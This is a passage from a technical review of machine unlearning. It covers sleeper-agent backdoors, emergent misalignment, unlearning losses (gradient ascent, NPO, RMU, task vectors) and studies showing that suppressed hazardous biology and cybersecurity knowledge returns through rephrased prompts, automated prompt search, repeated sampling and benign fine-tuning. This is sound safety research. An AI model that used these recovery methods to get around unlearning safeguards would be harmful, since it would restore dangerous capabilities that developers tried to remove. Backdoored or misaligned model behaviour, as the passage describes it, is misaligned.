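In a made-up case, suppose the task has an input of 3 and the trigger an input of 1, and the poisoned example (3, 1) has target 1. The smallest-norm solution is (0.3, 0.1), so the trigger alone produces an output of only 0.1. Adding the clean example (3, 0), with target 0, to the same run changes the solution to (0, 1), and the trigger alone now produces 1. But if the clean example is used in a later fine-tuning run instead, gradient descent changes only the first weight and ends at (0, 0.1). Training then doesn't reach the simplest fit to all the data, because the second run starts from the first run's weights and uses only the clean data.

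### Drifting back towards pretraining

Fine-tuning can also weaken ordinary safety training. Models become less likely to refuse dangerous requests after fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data, and sometimes after fine-tuning on harmless data. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that this is part of a general tendency, which they call elasticity, for models to return to the output distribution learned in pretraining.

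Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. Encoding a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is the token's training loss in different units, so reducing the loss is the same as compressing the data better. Ji and colleagues consider a model that compresses a large pretraining dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂, and an even smaller dataset D₃ from later fine-tuning. They derive that, as D₃ grows,

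rate of change for D₂ ≈ k · rate of change for D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|,

up to a constant factor. What changes here is how well the model compresses each dataset, after an adjustment that makes the datasets comparable. If there is a thousand times more pretraining data than alignment data, further fine-tuning should disturb the fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

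The proof relies on strong assumptions. It represents each dataset as a tree of possible sequences, assumes that a model captures the top levels of the tree perfectly, and assumes a particular distribution of probabilities across the branches. Ji and colleagues name that last assumption as the main theoretical limitation. A more basic problem is that the proof treats the model as compressing all three datasets jointly, so the order of training makes no difference. Fine-tuning works because the most recent data can have far more influence than its size suggests. If data influenced a model only in proportion to its size, alignment training on a thousandth of the total would hardly have changed the model.

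"Language Models Resist Alignment" tests two predictions. To test the first, called resistance, the researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forwards) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. For Llama2-7B on a dataset of instructions, the loss in the first comparison was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different texts, so the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

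The second prediction, rebound, is that a model with more alignment training will lose its effects faster when later fine-tuned in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples started with better scores but dropped faster and ended up worse. The drop slowed after the initial fall, which was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

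The models that had seen more positive data started with higher scores, which could explain why their scores dropped faster but not why they ended lower. Something about the earlier training must have made the negative examples more effective. It is less clear whether the models were returning to their pretraining behaviour, because the new data pushed them towards negative reviews and unsafe answers anyway. Fine-tuning on unrelated data would test this better. Ji and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining, not the strength of simplicity bias, so a larger rebound does not show that simplicity bias was the cause.

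### Narrow and general misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment provides the most direct measurement of which solutions fine-tuning tends to reach. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports this effect in models with only 0.5 billion weights, and after training a single rank-1 LoRA, which alters a weight matrix in just one direction.

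A model could fit the same data by giving bad advice only about medicine. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, asked why training doesn't find this narrower solution. To produce it, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects:

L = L_medical + λ · KL on other subjects,

where KL is the divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' outputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This gave them a narrow solution to compare with the general one that ordinary fine-tuning finds.

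The general solution was more efficient than the narrow one. When the learned changes were scaled to a range of sizes, it reached a lower loss on the medical data for a change of the same norm. It was also more stable, because adding noise to the learned change raised its loss more slowly. When the penalty was removed and training continued, the narrowly misaligned model became generally misaligned.

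These measurements favour one possible meaning of "simple", which is closeness to the starting model. The norm is the size of the change from the existing weights, so an efficient solution changes them little. A model that can already represent generally bad behaviour may need only a small change to use that representation. Bad advice in every subject may be simpler to describe than bad advice in medicine only, but the experiment doesn't measure description length.

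Turner and colleagues studied how a behaviour forms and did not try to remove it, so their results are only indirect evidence about persistence. If narrow solutions are generally inefficient and unstable, then a solution that removes one subject and keeps related ones intact should be too. An unlearning loss has a retain term that works much like their penalty, and later fine-tuning usually lacks that term. Without it, the model might leave the narrow solution, as theirs did. However, fine-tuning might not bring back the old knowledge, since the model could also move towards a different general solution.

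Other studies give this preference some support but also suggest caution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules, all for one model and one subject, to make training find a better-behaved solution. None combined a similar or lower training loss with better behaviour on other subjects. They could also predict from a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, so the pattern of misalignment partly depended on what the model had already learned.

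*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the effect is. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but a difference in length between the good and bad answers explained most of the fast reversal. When the answers were matched for length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Whether a behaviour seems easy or hard to remove could therefore depend on a superficial feature of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that scores can change substantially when different judges rate the same answers, and describes the cause of the broad effect as contested.

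### Reusing neurons from pretraining

If fine-tuned behaviours are easy to learn because they draw on what a model has already learned, this should be visible in individual neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used open-weight models with backdoors, emergent misalignment, or traits acquired through subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another's seemingly unrelated outputs.

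Shone and Dunlap studied neurons in the parts of a transformer that process each position in the text separately. When such a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the strength of its activation, to the network's running representation of the text. Its function therefore depends on which inputs activate it and what it adds. In their first case study, Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. Their comparison of neuron functions also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

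This fits the theory of diagonal networks, in which features from pretraining are easier to use than new ones. It may also explain why the pirate training failed to erase the backdoors. If a behaviour consists of new connections between existing functions, later training can override the connections but leave many of them, and the functions, in place. Reuse of existing functions does not prove that the connections survive, though, because training could remove them and leave only functions that every pretrained model has. Relearning would then be no faster than in a model that never had the behaviour.

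### When fine-tuning destroys abilities

Fine-tuning can also do lasting damage to abilities that nobody wanted to remove. In catastrophic forgetting, a network's performance on old tasks drops sharply when it trains on new ones. The term refers only to the drop in performance, so it applies whether the old abilities are suppressed or erased.

In the linear model with weights (2, 3), fine-tuning on the input (1, 1) with target 0 only suppressed the old abilities, because retraining on the same input with target 5 restored both weights. If the developer adds a second fine-tuning example, (1, −1), also with target 0, only the weights (0, 0) fit both examples. Retraining on (1, 1) with target 5 then gives (2.5, 2.5), the same result as in a model that had never learned the old weights. The first example left the difference between the two weights in place, and the second removed it.

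In this model, new data erases an old ability only if it conflicts with that ability in every direction the ability uses. If the data doesn't affect some of those directions, or if the old ability helps to fit the data, part of the ability remains. Jain and colleagues saw something similar in their compiled transformer. Its attention moved away from the a's only when they used the higher of two learning rates and counting a's no longer gave a shortcut to the number of b's. When the shortcut worked, the old ability was useful and its attention pattern survived even at the higher rate.

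The learning rate also mattered in the networks that Jain and colleagues trained. The probes for the number of a's became less accurate only after fine-tuning at the higher rate, in networks that had hardly practised counting b's. At the lower rate, which they describe as closer to common practice, the information remained. In the sleeper-agent replication, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that higher rates worked better even when the product of steps and learning rate was the same, so more total training does not explain the difference.

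Stronger training also damaged other abilities. For the most stubborn backdoor, in the 8-billion-weight model, the replicators raised the learning rate until pirate training halved the hateful responses. Performance on a set of mathematics problems then fell by more than 20%. They attribute much of the damage in such training to using answers written by a different model, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own answers protects its old abilities. They also expect that further training could recover most of the lost performance without bringing back the backdoor, which would mean that much of that damage was suppression too.

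A large drop in performance is poor evidence that a capability has been erased, even when the drop is unintended. Whether training erases a capability or only suppresses it seems to depend on how many of the mechanisms behind it conflict with the new data, and on whether training takes large enough steps for long enough to change them. A short unlearning run on a few thousand texts may conflict with only part of what a large model uses to answer questions about a subject.

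## What unlearning methods change inside the network

An unlearning run's loss partly determines how much of a capability the run conflicts with, because gradient descent changes only the weights that affect the loss. Four methods appear throughout the literature: gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO), representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) and task vector subtraction.

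### Making the text less probable

Gradient ascent, as the first section explained, uses the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. For a prompt x and a text y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on from the forget set, that is

L_GA = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

and training makes it as low as possible. Since the logarithm has no lowest value, training never reaches a point where the text is improbable enough.

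The push also grows as the text becomes less probable. A language model gives every possible next token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, a small change in its score changes log p by (1 − p) times that amount. In ordinary training, the push therefore shrinks as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent lowers p, so its push on the score grows from 0.01 when p is 0.99 to 0.99 when p is 0.01. Ren and colleagues report that the inventors of NPO argue this runaway process makes models collapse. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the damage to penalising every token indiscriminately. A document about a virus consists largely of ordinary words, and the loss makes those less probable too.

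Gradient ascent doesn't specify what the model should produce instead. Every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternatives gain most. Suppose that after "The World Health Organization was founded in", a model gives "1948" a probability of 0.90, "April" 0.08 and "1949" 0.02. The score of "April" then rises four times as fast as that of "1949", and the model may well continue with "April 1948".

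Researchers disagree about whether to classify gradient ascent as removal or suppression. Ren and colleagues list it among the methods intended to remove knowledge, because it is meant to undo the effect of training. Yoon and colleagues count it as suppression, because lowering the probability of a text doesn't make a model resemble one that never saw it. The loss supports their classification, since training can reduce it without removing any of the facts behind the text.

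Most versions add a retain term to limit the damage. This can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set, or the KL divergence between the outputs of the new and original models on that set, which explicitly penalises any change in how the model handles retained text. If an ability survives because the model also uses it on retained text, the retain term is enough to explain why, without any implicit bias.

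The two terms often pull the weights in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues describe a method by Bu and colleagues that deals with this by scaling both gradients to length 1 and subtracting one from the other:

g = g_retain/‖g_retain‖ − g_forget/‖g_forget‖.

A small step against g lowers the loss on the retained text and raises it on the forgotten text. But g is perpendicular to the sum of the two scaled gradients, so the update never moves the weights in the direction that the gradients share. The length of g falls from about 1.41 when the gradients are perpendicular to each other to 0.2 when their cosine similarity is 0.98. The more the hazardous and harmless texts depend on the same weights in the same way, the less this method changes those weights.

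### Negative preference optimisation

NPO keeps the aim of gradient ascent but gives the loss a floor. It compares the probability of a text under the current model, π, with its probability under the original model, π_ref:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β log(π/π_ref)),

averaged over the forget set. Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. If r stands for the ratio π/π_ref, the loss simplifies to

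L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

which approaches zero as r does. Compared with gradient ascent, the push on log π is multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1, so the two methods begin identically. Now take β = 0.1 and a passage of 20 tokens. Once each token is on average a tenth as probable as before, r is 10⁻²⁰ and the factor is about 0.02, so training has almost stopped pushing. Ren and colleagues cite a proof that NPO diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

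The floor protects the rest of the model, but NPO still penalises only the probability of particular texts, not whether a correct answer stays more probable than the wrong ones. If the correct answer starts out a million times as probable as a wrong one and training cuts its probability by a factor of a thousand, it is still a thousand times as probable as the wrong one.

### Scrambling the activations

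RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, ignores the output and works on the activations at one chosen layer. Its two terms are

L_forget = ‖a′ − c·u‖² and L_retain = ‖a′ − a‖²,

where a and a′ are the activations of the original and the modified model. The vector u is a random direction of length 1, picked once before training, and c is a large constant. On hazardous text, the loss asks for activations close to one large, meaningless vector. On ordinary text, it asks for the activations the model had before.

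Weights after the chosen layer can't affect the activations at that layer, so they get no gradient from either term of the loss. Li and colleagues applied the loss in Zephyr-7B about a quarter of the way through its 32 layers. RMU therefore leaves the weights of the later layers unchanged, including whatever they contribute to answering questions about viruses.

Researchers compared the unlearned Zephyr model with the original on hazardous prompts and found the pattern expected from the loss. The two models' activations were similar up to the chosen layer, where the unlearned model's activations suddenly became much larger and pointed in a different direction. The unlearned model then produced gibberish. Large noise disrupts the output partly because each layer of a transformer rescales its input to a standard size. If the useful signal has length 1 and the noise has length 20 at a right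 angle to it, rescaling the total to length 1 shrinks the signal to about 0.05.

When the researchers cancelled the noise, the model wrote coherently again. It regained about 71% of its lost score on the biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity questions. Some answers still differed from the original model's, so noise does not account for the whole effect. RMU may also have changed what some neurons add to the network's representation of hazardous text. If neurons that once helped with those topics now add noise instead, cancelling the noise would not restore their old contribution. The researchers tried to test this idea, but the results were inconclusive.

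The finding that RMU suppresses knowledge provides little evidence about implicit regularisation. RMU's loss directly trains the model to produce disruption on hazardous topics, so a hidden preference for simple solutions isn't needed to explain the suppression. Gradient ascent and NPO are a better test because their losses don't specify the mechanism.

### Subtracting a task vector

A task vector is the change in the weights when a model learns more about something. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model to strengthen the unwanted ability, then moves the original weights the opposite way:

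τ = θ_strengthened − θ_original, and θ_new = θ_original − ατ.

The number α sets the size of the step. The fine-tuning that produces τ minimises an ordinary loss, but subtracting τ involves no loss function, so the method itself doesn't penalise harm to other abilities or check that the unwanted one has gone.

A task vector contains only the directions that the strengthening data used, so subtracting it leaves every other direction unchanged. For example, the linear model with weights (2, 3) from earlier sections outputs 5 on the input (1, 1). Fine-tuning it on that input with a target of 7 gives (3, 4), so the task vector is (1, 1). Subtracting 2.5 times that vector from the original weights gives (−0.5, 0.5), which outputs 0 on (1, 1). Fine-tuning towards a target of 0 produced the same weights, and the second is still larger than the first by 1.

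### Networks with legible weights

Nobody can list what a language model knows by reading its weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied unlearning in networks that are small enough for this. Each has two layers and learns a logical formula such as

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈).

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true when all the variables in at least one clause are true. A clause represents a concept that a language model might know. In a trained network, some neurons have large positive weights on the variables of a clause and push the output towards "true" when all of them are true. Other neurons push the output down when some variables are true but no clause is complete. A table of the first-layer weights shows which clauses the network has stored.

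Kodama and colleagues removed one or two clauses from each network using gradient ascent, a task vector or distillation. In their version of distillation, a new network with random weights learns to imitate the old one on data without the target clause. They tuned each method in one standard setting so that the network never detected the target clause but still detected the others as well as possible. Then they fine-tuned the networks for at most 60 steps on examples of the target clause, of the other clauses, or of all clauses together. They defined recovery time as the number of steps until a network detects the target clause in 80% of the cases that satisfy it.

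| Method | Retraining data | Recovery time, no shared variables | Runs that failed | Recovery time, shared variables | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Target clause | 7 | 0% | 6 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | All clauses | 9 | 0% | 8 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | Other clauses | 37 | 54% | 25 | 17% |
| Task vector | Target clause | 10 | 0% | 5 | 0% |
| Task vector | All clauses | 10 | 0% | 6 | 0% |
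| Task vector | Other clauses | 14 | 17% | 6 | 0% |
| Distillation | Target clause | 17 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Distillation | All clauses | None recovered | 100% | None recovered | 100% |
| Distillation | Other clauses | None recovered | 100% | 59 | 94% |

The times are medians over the runs that recovered. (Kodama and colleagues call the unit a step in some places and an epoch in others.)

A distilled network never held the clause in its own weights, so its recovery time roughly indicates how long it takes to learn the clause from scratch. When retrained on the target clause, networks treated with gradient ascent had a clear head start, recovering in 7 steps compared with 17 for distilled networks. The head start after task-vector subtraction was smaller when the clauses shared no variables. The comparison is imperfect because the distilled networks also store the remaining clauses differently.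 Kodama and colleagues suggest that adding another clause to this new arrangement is difficult, which may be why retraining on all the data failed.

More surprisingly, retraining on the other clauses often restored the target clause after gradient ascent or task-vector subtraction, even though the retraining examples contained no instance of it. The 80% threshold counts only correct detections, so a network that output "true" more readily on every input would also pass. But the failures of the distilled networks suggest that retraining on the other clauses does not by itself make a network output "true" more readily.

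The weights explain much of the difference between the methods. Kodama and colleagues measured the cosine distance between each network's first-layer weights before and after removal, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones. Without shared variables, the average distance after gradient ascent was 0.000 for the neurons that detect clauses and 0.002 for the ones that correct false alarms. After task-vector subtraction, the distances were 0.004 and 0.017, respectively. With shared variables, all four distances were at most 0.007. The pattern of weights that encoded the target clause had hardly changed, even though detection of the clause had fallen to zero.

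After distillation, the cosine distances were close to 1. This is weaker evidence of removal than it looks, because a network trained from new random weights would probably assign clauses to different neurons even if it had learned all of them. Cosine distance also ignores length, so it would not detect an unlearning method that shrank all the weights of a clause by the same proportion.

### Drift or reversal

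Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for recovery without target examples. The first is that removal changes the weights only just enough to suppress the clause, so almost any later change could restore it. The second is that the clauses share parts of the network, so retraining on the others would repair the shared parts and reverse the removal.

To decide between them, they measured the direction of recovery. For each neuron and clause, they took the change in the weights during removal, d₀, and the change during retraining, d_f. They split d_f into a part parallel to d₀ and a part perpendicular to it, and computed

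parallel fraction = ‖parallel part of d_f‖ / ‖d_f‖.

Suppose removal lowers the four weights of a clause by 1 each, and retraining raises them by 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The parallel fraction is then about 0.97. Random movement would give an average of about 0.42 for the study's shortest clauses, which have four variables, and 0.29 for its longest, which have eight.

Across 13 settings, the average parallel fraction for the target clause was between 0.97 and 1.00 after task-vector subtraction, whichever data the retraining used. After gradient ascent, it was between 0.85 and 1.00. Random drift can't produce fractions this high, and Kodama and colleagues conclude that recovery tends to restore the original encoding. The other clauses also recovered faster and more reliably when they shared variables with the target, as expected if retraining repairs shared parts.

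The evidence that retraining specifically reverses the removal is less conclusive. The four variables of a clause are interchangeable, so any training that strengthens or weakens the clause is likely to move their weights together. Removal and retraining would then move the weights along nearly the same line, even if retraining did not specifically tend to undo the removal. After task-vector subtraction, the clauses that nobody tried to remove had parallel fractions almost as high, from 0.91 to 1.00, and their weights moved about as far. After gradient ascent, their fractions were lower, from 0.71 to 0.99.

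A linear model shows how related data can restore part of a removed ability. At the silenced weights (−0.5, 0.5), fine-tuning on the input (1, 0) with its old target of 2 changes the weights to (2, 0.5). The output on (1, 1) rises from 0 to 2.5, half its original value, although (1, 1) was not in the fine-tuning data. The removal had damaged a weight that both tasks use, so restoring it for one task partly restores the other. In Kodama and colleagues' networks, the other clauses still worked after the removal, but their stored weights also moved back along the path of the removal during retraining, which suggests that the removal had disturbed them slightly.

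The near-identical weights are very consistent with a bias towards small changes, but the experiment does not distinguish that bias from simplicity bias, because it did not vary how strongly training favoured simple functions. It does show how much the starting weights matter, since gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction, which started from the old network, preserved its encoding of the clause, while distillation from random weights did not.

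### Storage and retrieval

Language models are too large for this kind of inspection, but researchers have a rough picture of where they keep facts. As *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, facts seem to reside mainly in the MLP layers, which contain the kind of neuron described in the previous section. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of its neurons' fixed vectors,

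output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ,

where each vᵢ can carry factual knowledge and each coefficient mᵢ, the neuron's activation, depends on the text. Attention heads then help to move and extract the information. An unlearning method can therefore change the stored vectors v, or it can change retrieval, which includes the coefficients m and the attention that brings the right information together.

Evidence from several methods suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model retrieves knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* measured how much each word of a prompt contributes to the answer, across six unlearning methods, three language models and three benchmarks. Unlearning appeared to work by disrupting the model's focus on the keywords in a question. Much of the knowledge came back when the prompt emphasized those keywords, with no change to the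 weights, so training could not have destroyed the vectors that stored that knowledge.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined the intermediate layers using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Most of the approximate unlearning methods it examined left recoverable information about the forgotten material in those layers, even when tests of the model's output indicated success.

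RMU does not fit either category neatly. In Li and colleagues' implementation, training changes the output vectors of neurons in a few early layers. These output vectors are stored vectors in the formula above. But the main effect is to add a lot of noise to the network and prevent later layers from using the information they hold. A method can therefore change stored vectors without erasing the fact needed to answer a question.

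### Twenty-three unlearned models

The second case study in Shone and Dunlap's post for Anthropic is the broadest look inside unlearned language models so far. They examined publicly available models after unlearning for WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP, to find out how each family of methods lowered the score and whether the facts remained. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

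Shone and Dunlap's study covered 23 unlearned models, some of which scored close to chance on the usual multiple-choice test, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Shone and Dunlap also used a test without the answer letters, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the full text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models (61%), the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

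The losses of gradient ascent and NPO allow this pattern, since both can make an answer much less probable without making it less probable than the alternatives. However, a model that had never been trained on computer security might also rank the right answer first more than a quarter of the time, if the wrong answers are worded less naturally. Selecting questions that the original model got right would tend to include these easily guessed ones. A model trained on data with computer security filtered out would therefore give a better baseline than chance.

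The study found two main ways of hiding the answers. In one, text about cybersecurity triggers a disruption of the network's internal computation, and other text does not. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, like the ones in the sleeper-agent experiments, except that the trigger makes the model fail to answer. The noise that RMU added in Zephyr fits this description. 新智元 reports that the methods with the most convincing scores on the usual test worked this way.

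In the other, the network works out the answer and then suppresses it near the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) and TAR (a method meant to withstand later fine-tuning) all did this. The correct answer seemed to emerge partway through the layers and lost its lead only towards the end. Training did this by strengthening a group of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, making their activations 3 to 50 times as large, and hundreds of times as large with TAR. In the weighted sum above, this corresponds to changing the coefficients m while leaving the stored vectors in place. The late suppression also resembles the late divergence in activations that *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* reported.

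Interventions on the networks add causal evidence. In several models, restoring a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 MLP neurons to their state before unlearning put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. The researchers also found that unlearning had shifted the models' internal signals on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, cancelling this shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A model can therefore fail the ranking test and still have most of the knowledge.

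A companion study by Anthropic on how neurons represent facts helps explain why a change this small would not erase much. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, the researchers had to disable between 44 and 273 neurons to delete the fact. When they disabled the neurons that helped a model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it used the remaining clues and answered with Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer.

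Hazardous and harmless facts also share neurons. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on questions about who wrote the fourth gospel. In both cases it pushes the output towards the word "John". Disabling this neuron to remove knowledge of the tool would also make the model worse on the Bible, and the loss would penalise that if the retain set included religious texts. A mechanism that acts only on cybersecurity text, leaving the neuron unchanged, can satisfy both the forget and retain terms of the loss.

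## How much removed knowledge comes back

How well such a mechanism works depends on what people can do to the model. A chatbot user can only type prompts. A customer of a fine-tuning service can also upload examples for the provider to train the model on, but can't access the weights. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it, compress it or change its activations directly.

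### Conversation only

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested how much knowledge prompts alone can recover. The researchers taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-weight model, about all 200 of TOFU's invented authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Four change the weights: NPO, its variant SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which also rewards the model for plausible alternative answers. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, leave the weights alone and add material to the model's input, so they can only suppress the knowledge.

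The researchers first measured forget quality, the standard TOFU score. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) explains that this score is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the unlearned model's outputs on the forgotten authors with those of a model that never learned about them. It is easy to misread as the share of facts forgotten. A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, but with few questions the test can miss a large one. For the 40 questions about two authors, the p-value drops below 0.05 only if the cumulative distributions of the two models' scores are at least about 0.30 apart at some point. For the 400 questions about 20 authors, a gap of about 0.10 is enough.

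Gupta and colleagues then attacked the four weight-changing methods in the two-author case. A second language model rewrote each of the 40 questions in eight styles and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Replies counted as recoveries, 2 authors |
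|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | Not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | Not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

By these figures, unlearning barely made the facts harder to recover. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a Microsoft Research blog post about the study, describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

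Some of the information clearly survived. In one reply, the NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his style, which it could not have done by guessing. But the overall rates are hard to interpret because the study does not report how often a model that never learned about the authors would pass the same test.

That rate could be high. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and found that the judge was right on seven. In two of the three errors, the judge counted an invented answer as a recovery. When asked about the jobs of one author's parents, the model answered architect and journalist. The correct answer was florist and game developer, but the judge still scored the reply 0.739. A model that was never trained on facts about the author would make up similar answers. Other answers are easy to guess. The study's main example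 of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which the surname suggests.

The plainest of the eight styles was close to simply asking the question, and it succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. These rates are hard to reconcile with the high forget quality of NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, unless a model trained without data on the authors would also often score above 0.2.

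Translating the questions recovered very little. Gupta and colleagues asked them in seven other languages, and 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. Kotha and colleagues had much more success with translated prompts, but they were trying to recover general abilities and harmful answers, not individual facts. The scoring Gupta and colleagues used may also explain part of the difference, because it counted words shared with a reference answer. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in another script would have scored close to zero. The leak rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

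Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, introduced the automated attack that Gupta and colleagues adapted, and judged replies more strictly than Gupta and colleagues did. For each question, their program could try up to 4,220 prompts, keeping the most successful and rewriting them. They tested seven unlearning methods, each used to remove 20 TOFU authors from a one-billion-weight model. Depending on the method, plain questions recovered 0% to 4.75% of the answers, and the search recovered 8.25% to 60%. On 100 biology questions from WMDP, six unlearned versions of an eight-billion-weight Llama model scored 21% to 32% when asked normally and 31% to 93% with the search.

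The search sometimes produced different results for methods that had performed alike on other tests. NPO and SimNPO had similar scores on the biology questions before the attack, and similar curves when Rybak and colleagues retrained the models on the removed material. But the search recovered 60% of the answers after NPO and 33% after SimNPO. On TOFU, it recovered more after SimNPO (60%) than after NPO (36.25%). Resistance to retraining is therefore a poor guide to resistance to prompts, and a method that does well on one kind of knowledge may do badly on another.

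An unlearned model can also leak without a search. Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, whereas chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. *Leak@k* reports that forgotten information reliably resurfaces under this ordinary sampling with almost all existing methods. If a model gives the correct answer with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in k attempts is

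1 − (1 − p)^k.

An answer that a model gives 1% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. NPO and gradient ascent only lower an answer's probability, so repeated sampling can still recover it. Rybak and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per question using a fixed attack prompt and found the correct one for 45.25% of the TOFU questions after unlearning with SimNPO, but for only 1.75% after RMU.

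### Fine-tuning services

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) cites a suggestion by Che and colleagues that fine-tuning tends to recover at least as much removed knowledge as prompts can, though a particular prompt could still recover more than a particular fine-tuning run.

A company that offers fine-tuning can screen out hazardous text from the examples customers upload, but this would not help much if harmless examples also restored the removed knowledge. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* found that ordinary web text could restore it, though such text includes some biology. Mathematics problems provide a cleaner test. In a short 2026 project, a researcher took six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology and fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The original model scored 73.2% on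 WMDP's biology questions.

| Method | Biology before | Biology after | Share of lost score regained | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| "I don't know" training | 35.2% | 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
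| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 26.4% | 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

School mathematics contains no virology, so fine-tuning on it can't have taught the models the answers. After RMU, fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost score, while general knowledge fell slightly. The last row should be interpreted differently because that model had been reduced to guessing on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and fine-tuning raised both scores. ILU, an addition designed to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning, reduced the recovery but did not prevent it.

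A linear account of the bias towards small change does not fully explain these results. In a linear model, training on unrelated inputs would preserve both the knowledge and its suppression. Training on mathematics problems could undo the suppression only because those problems use some of the same weights as the suppression. That makes sense for RMU, because it adds its disruption in early layers that process every kind of text.

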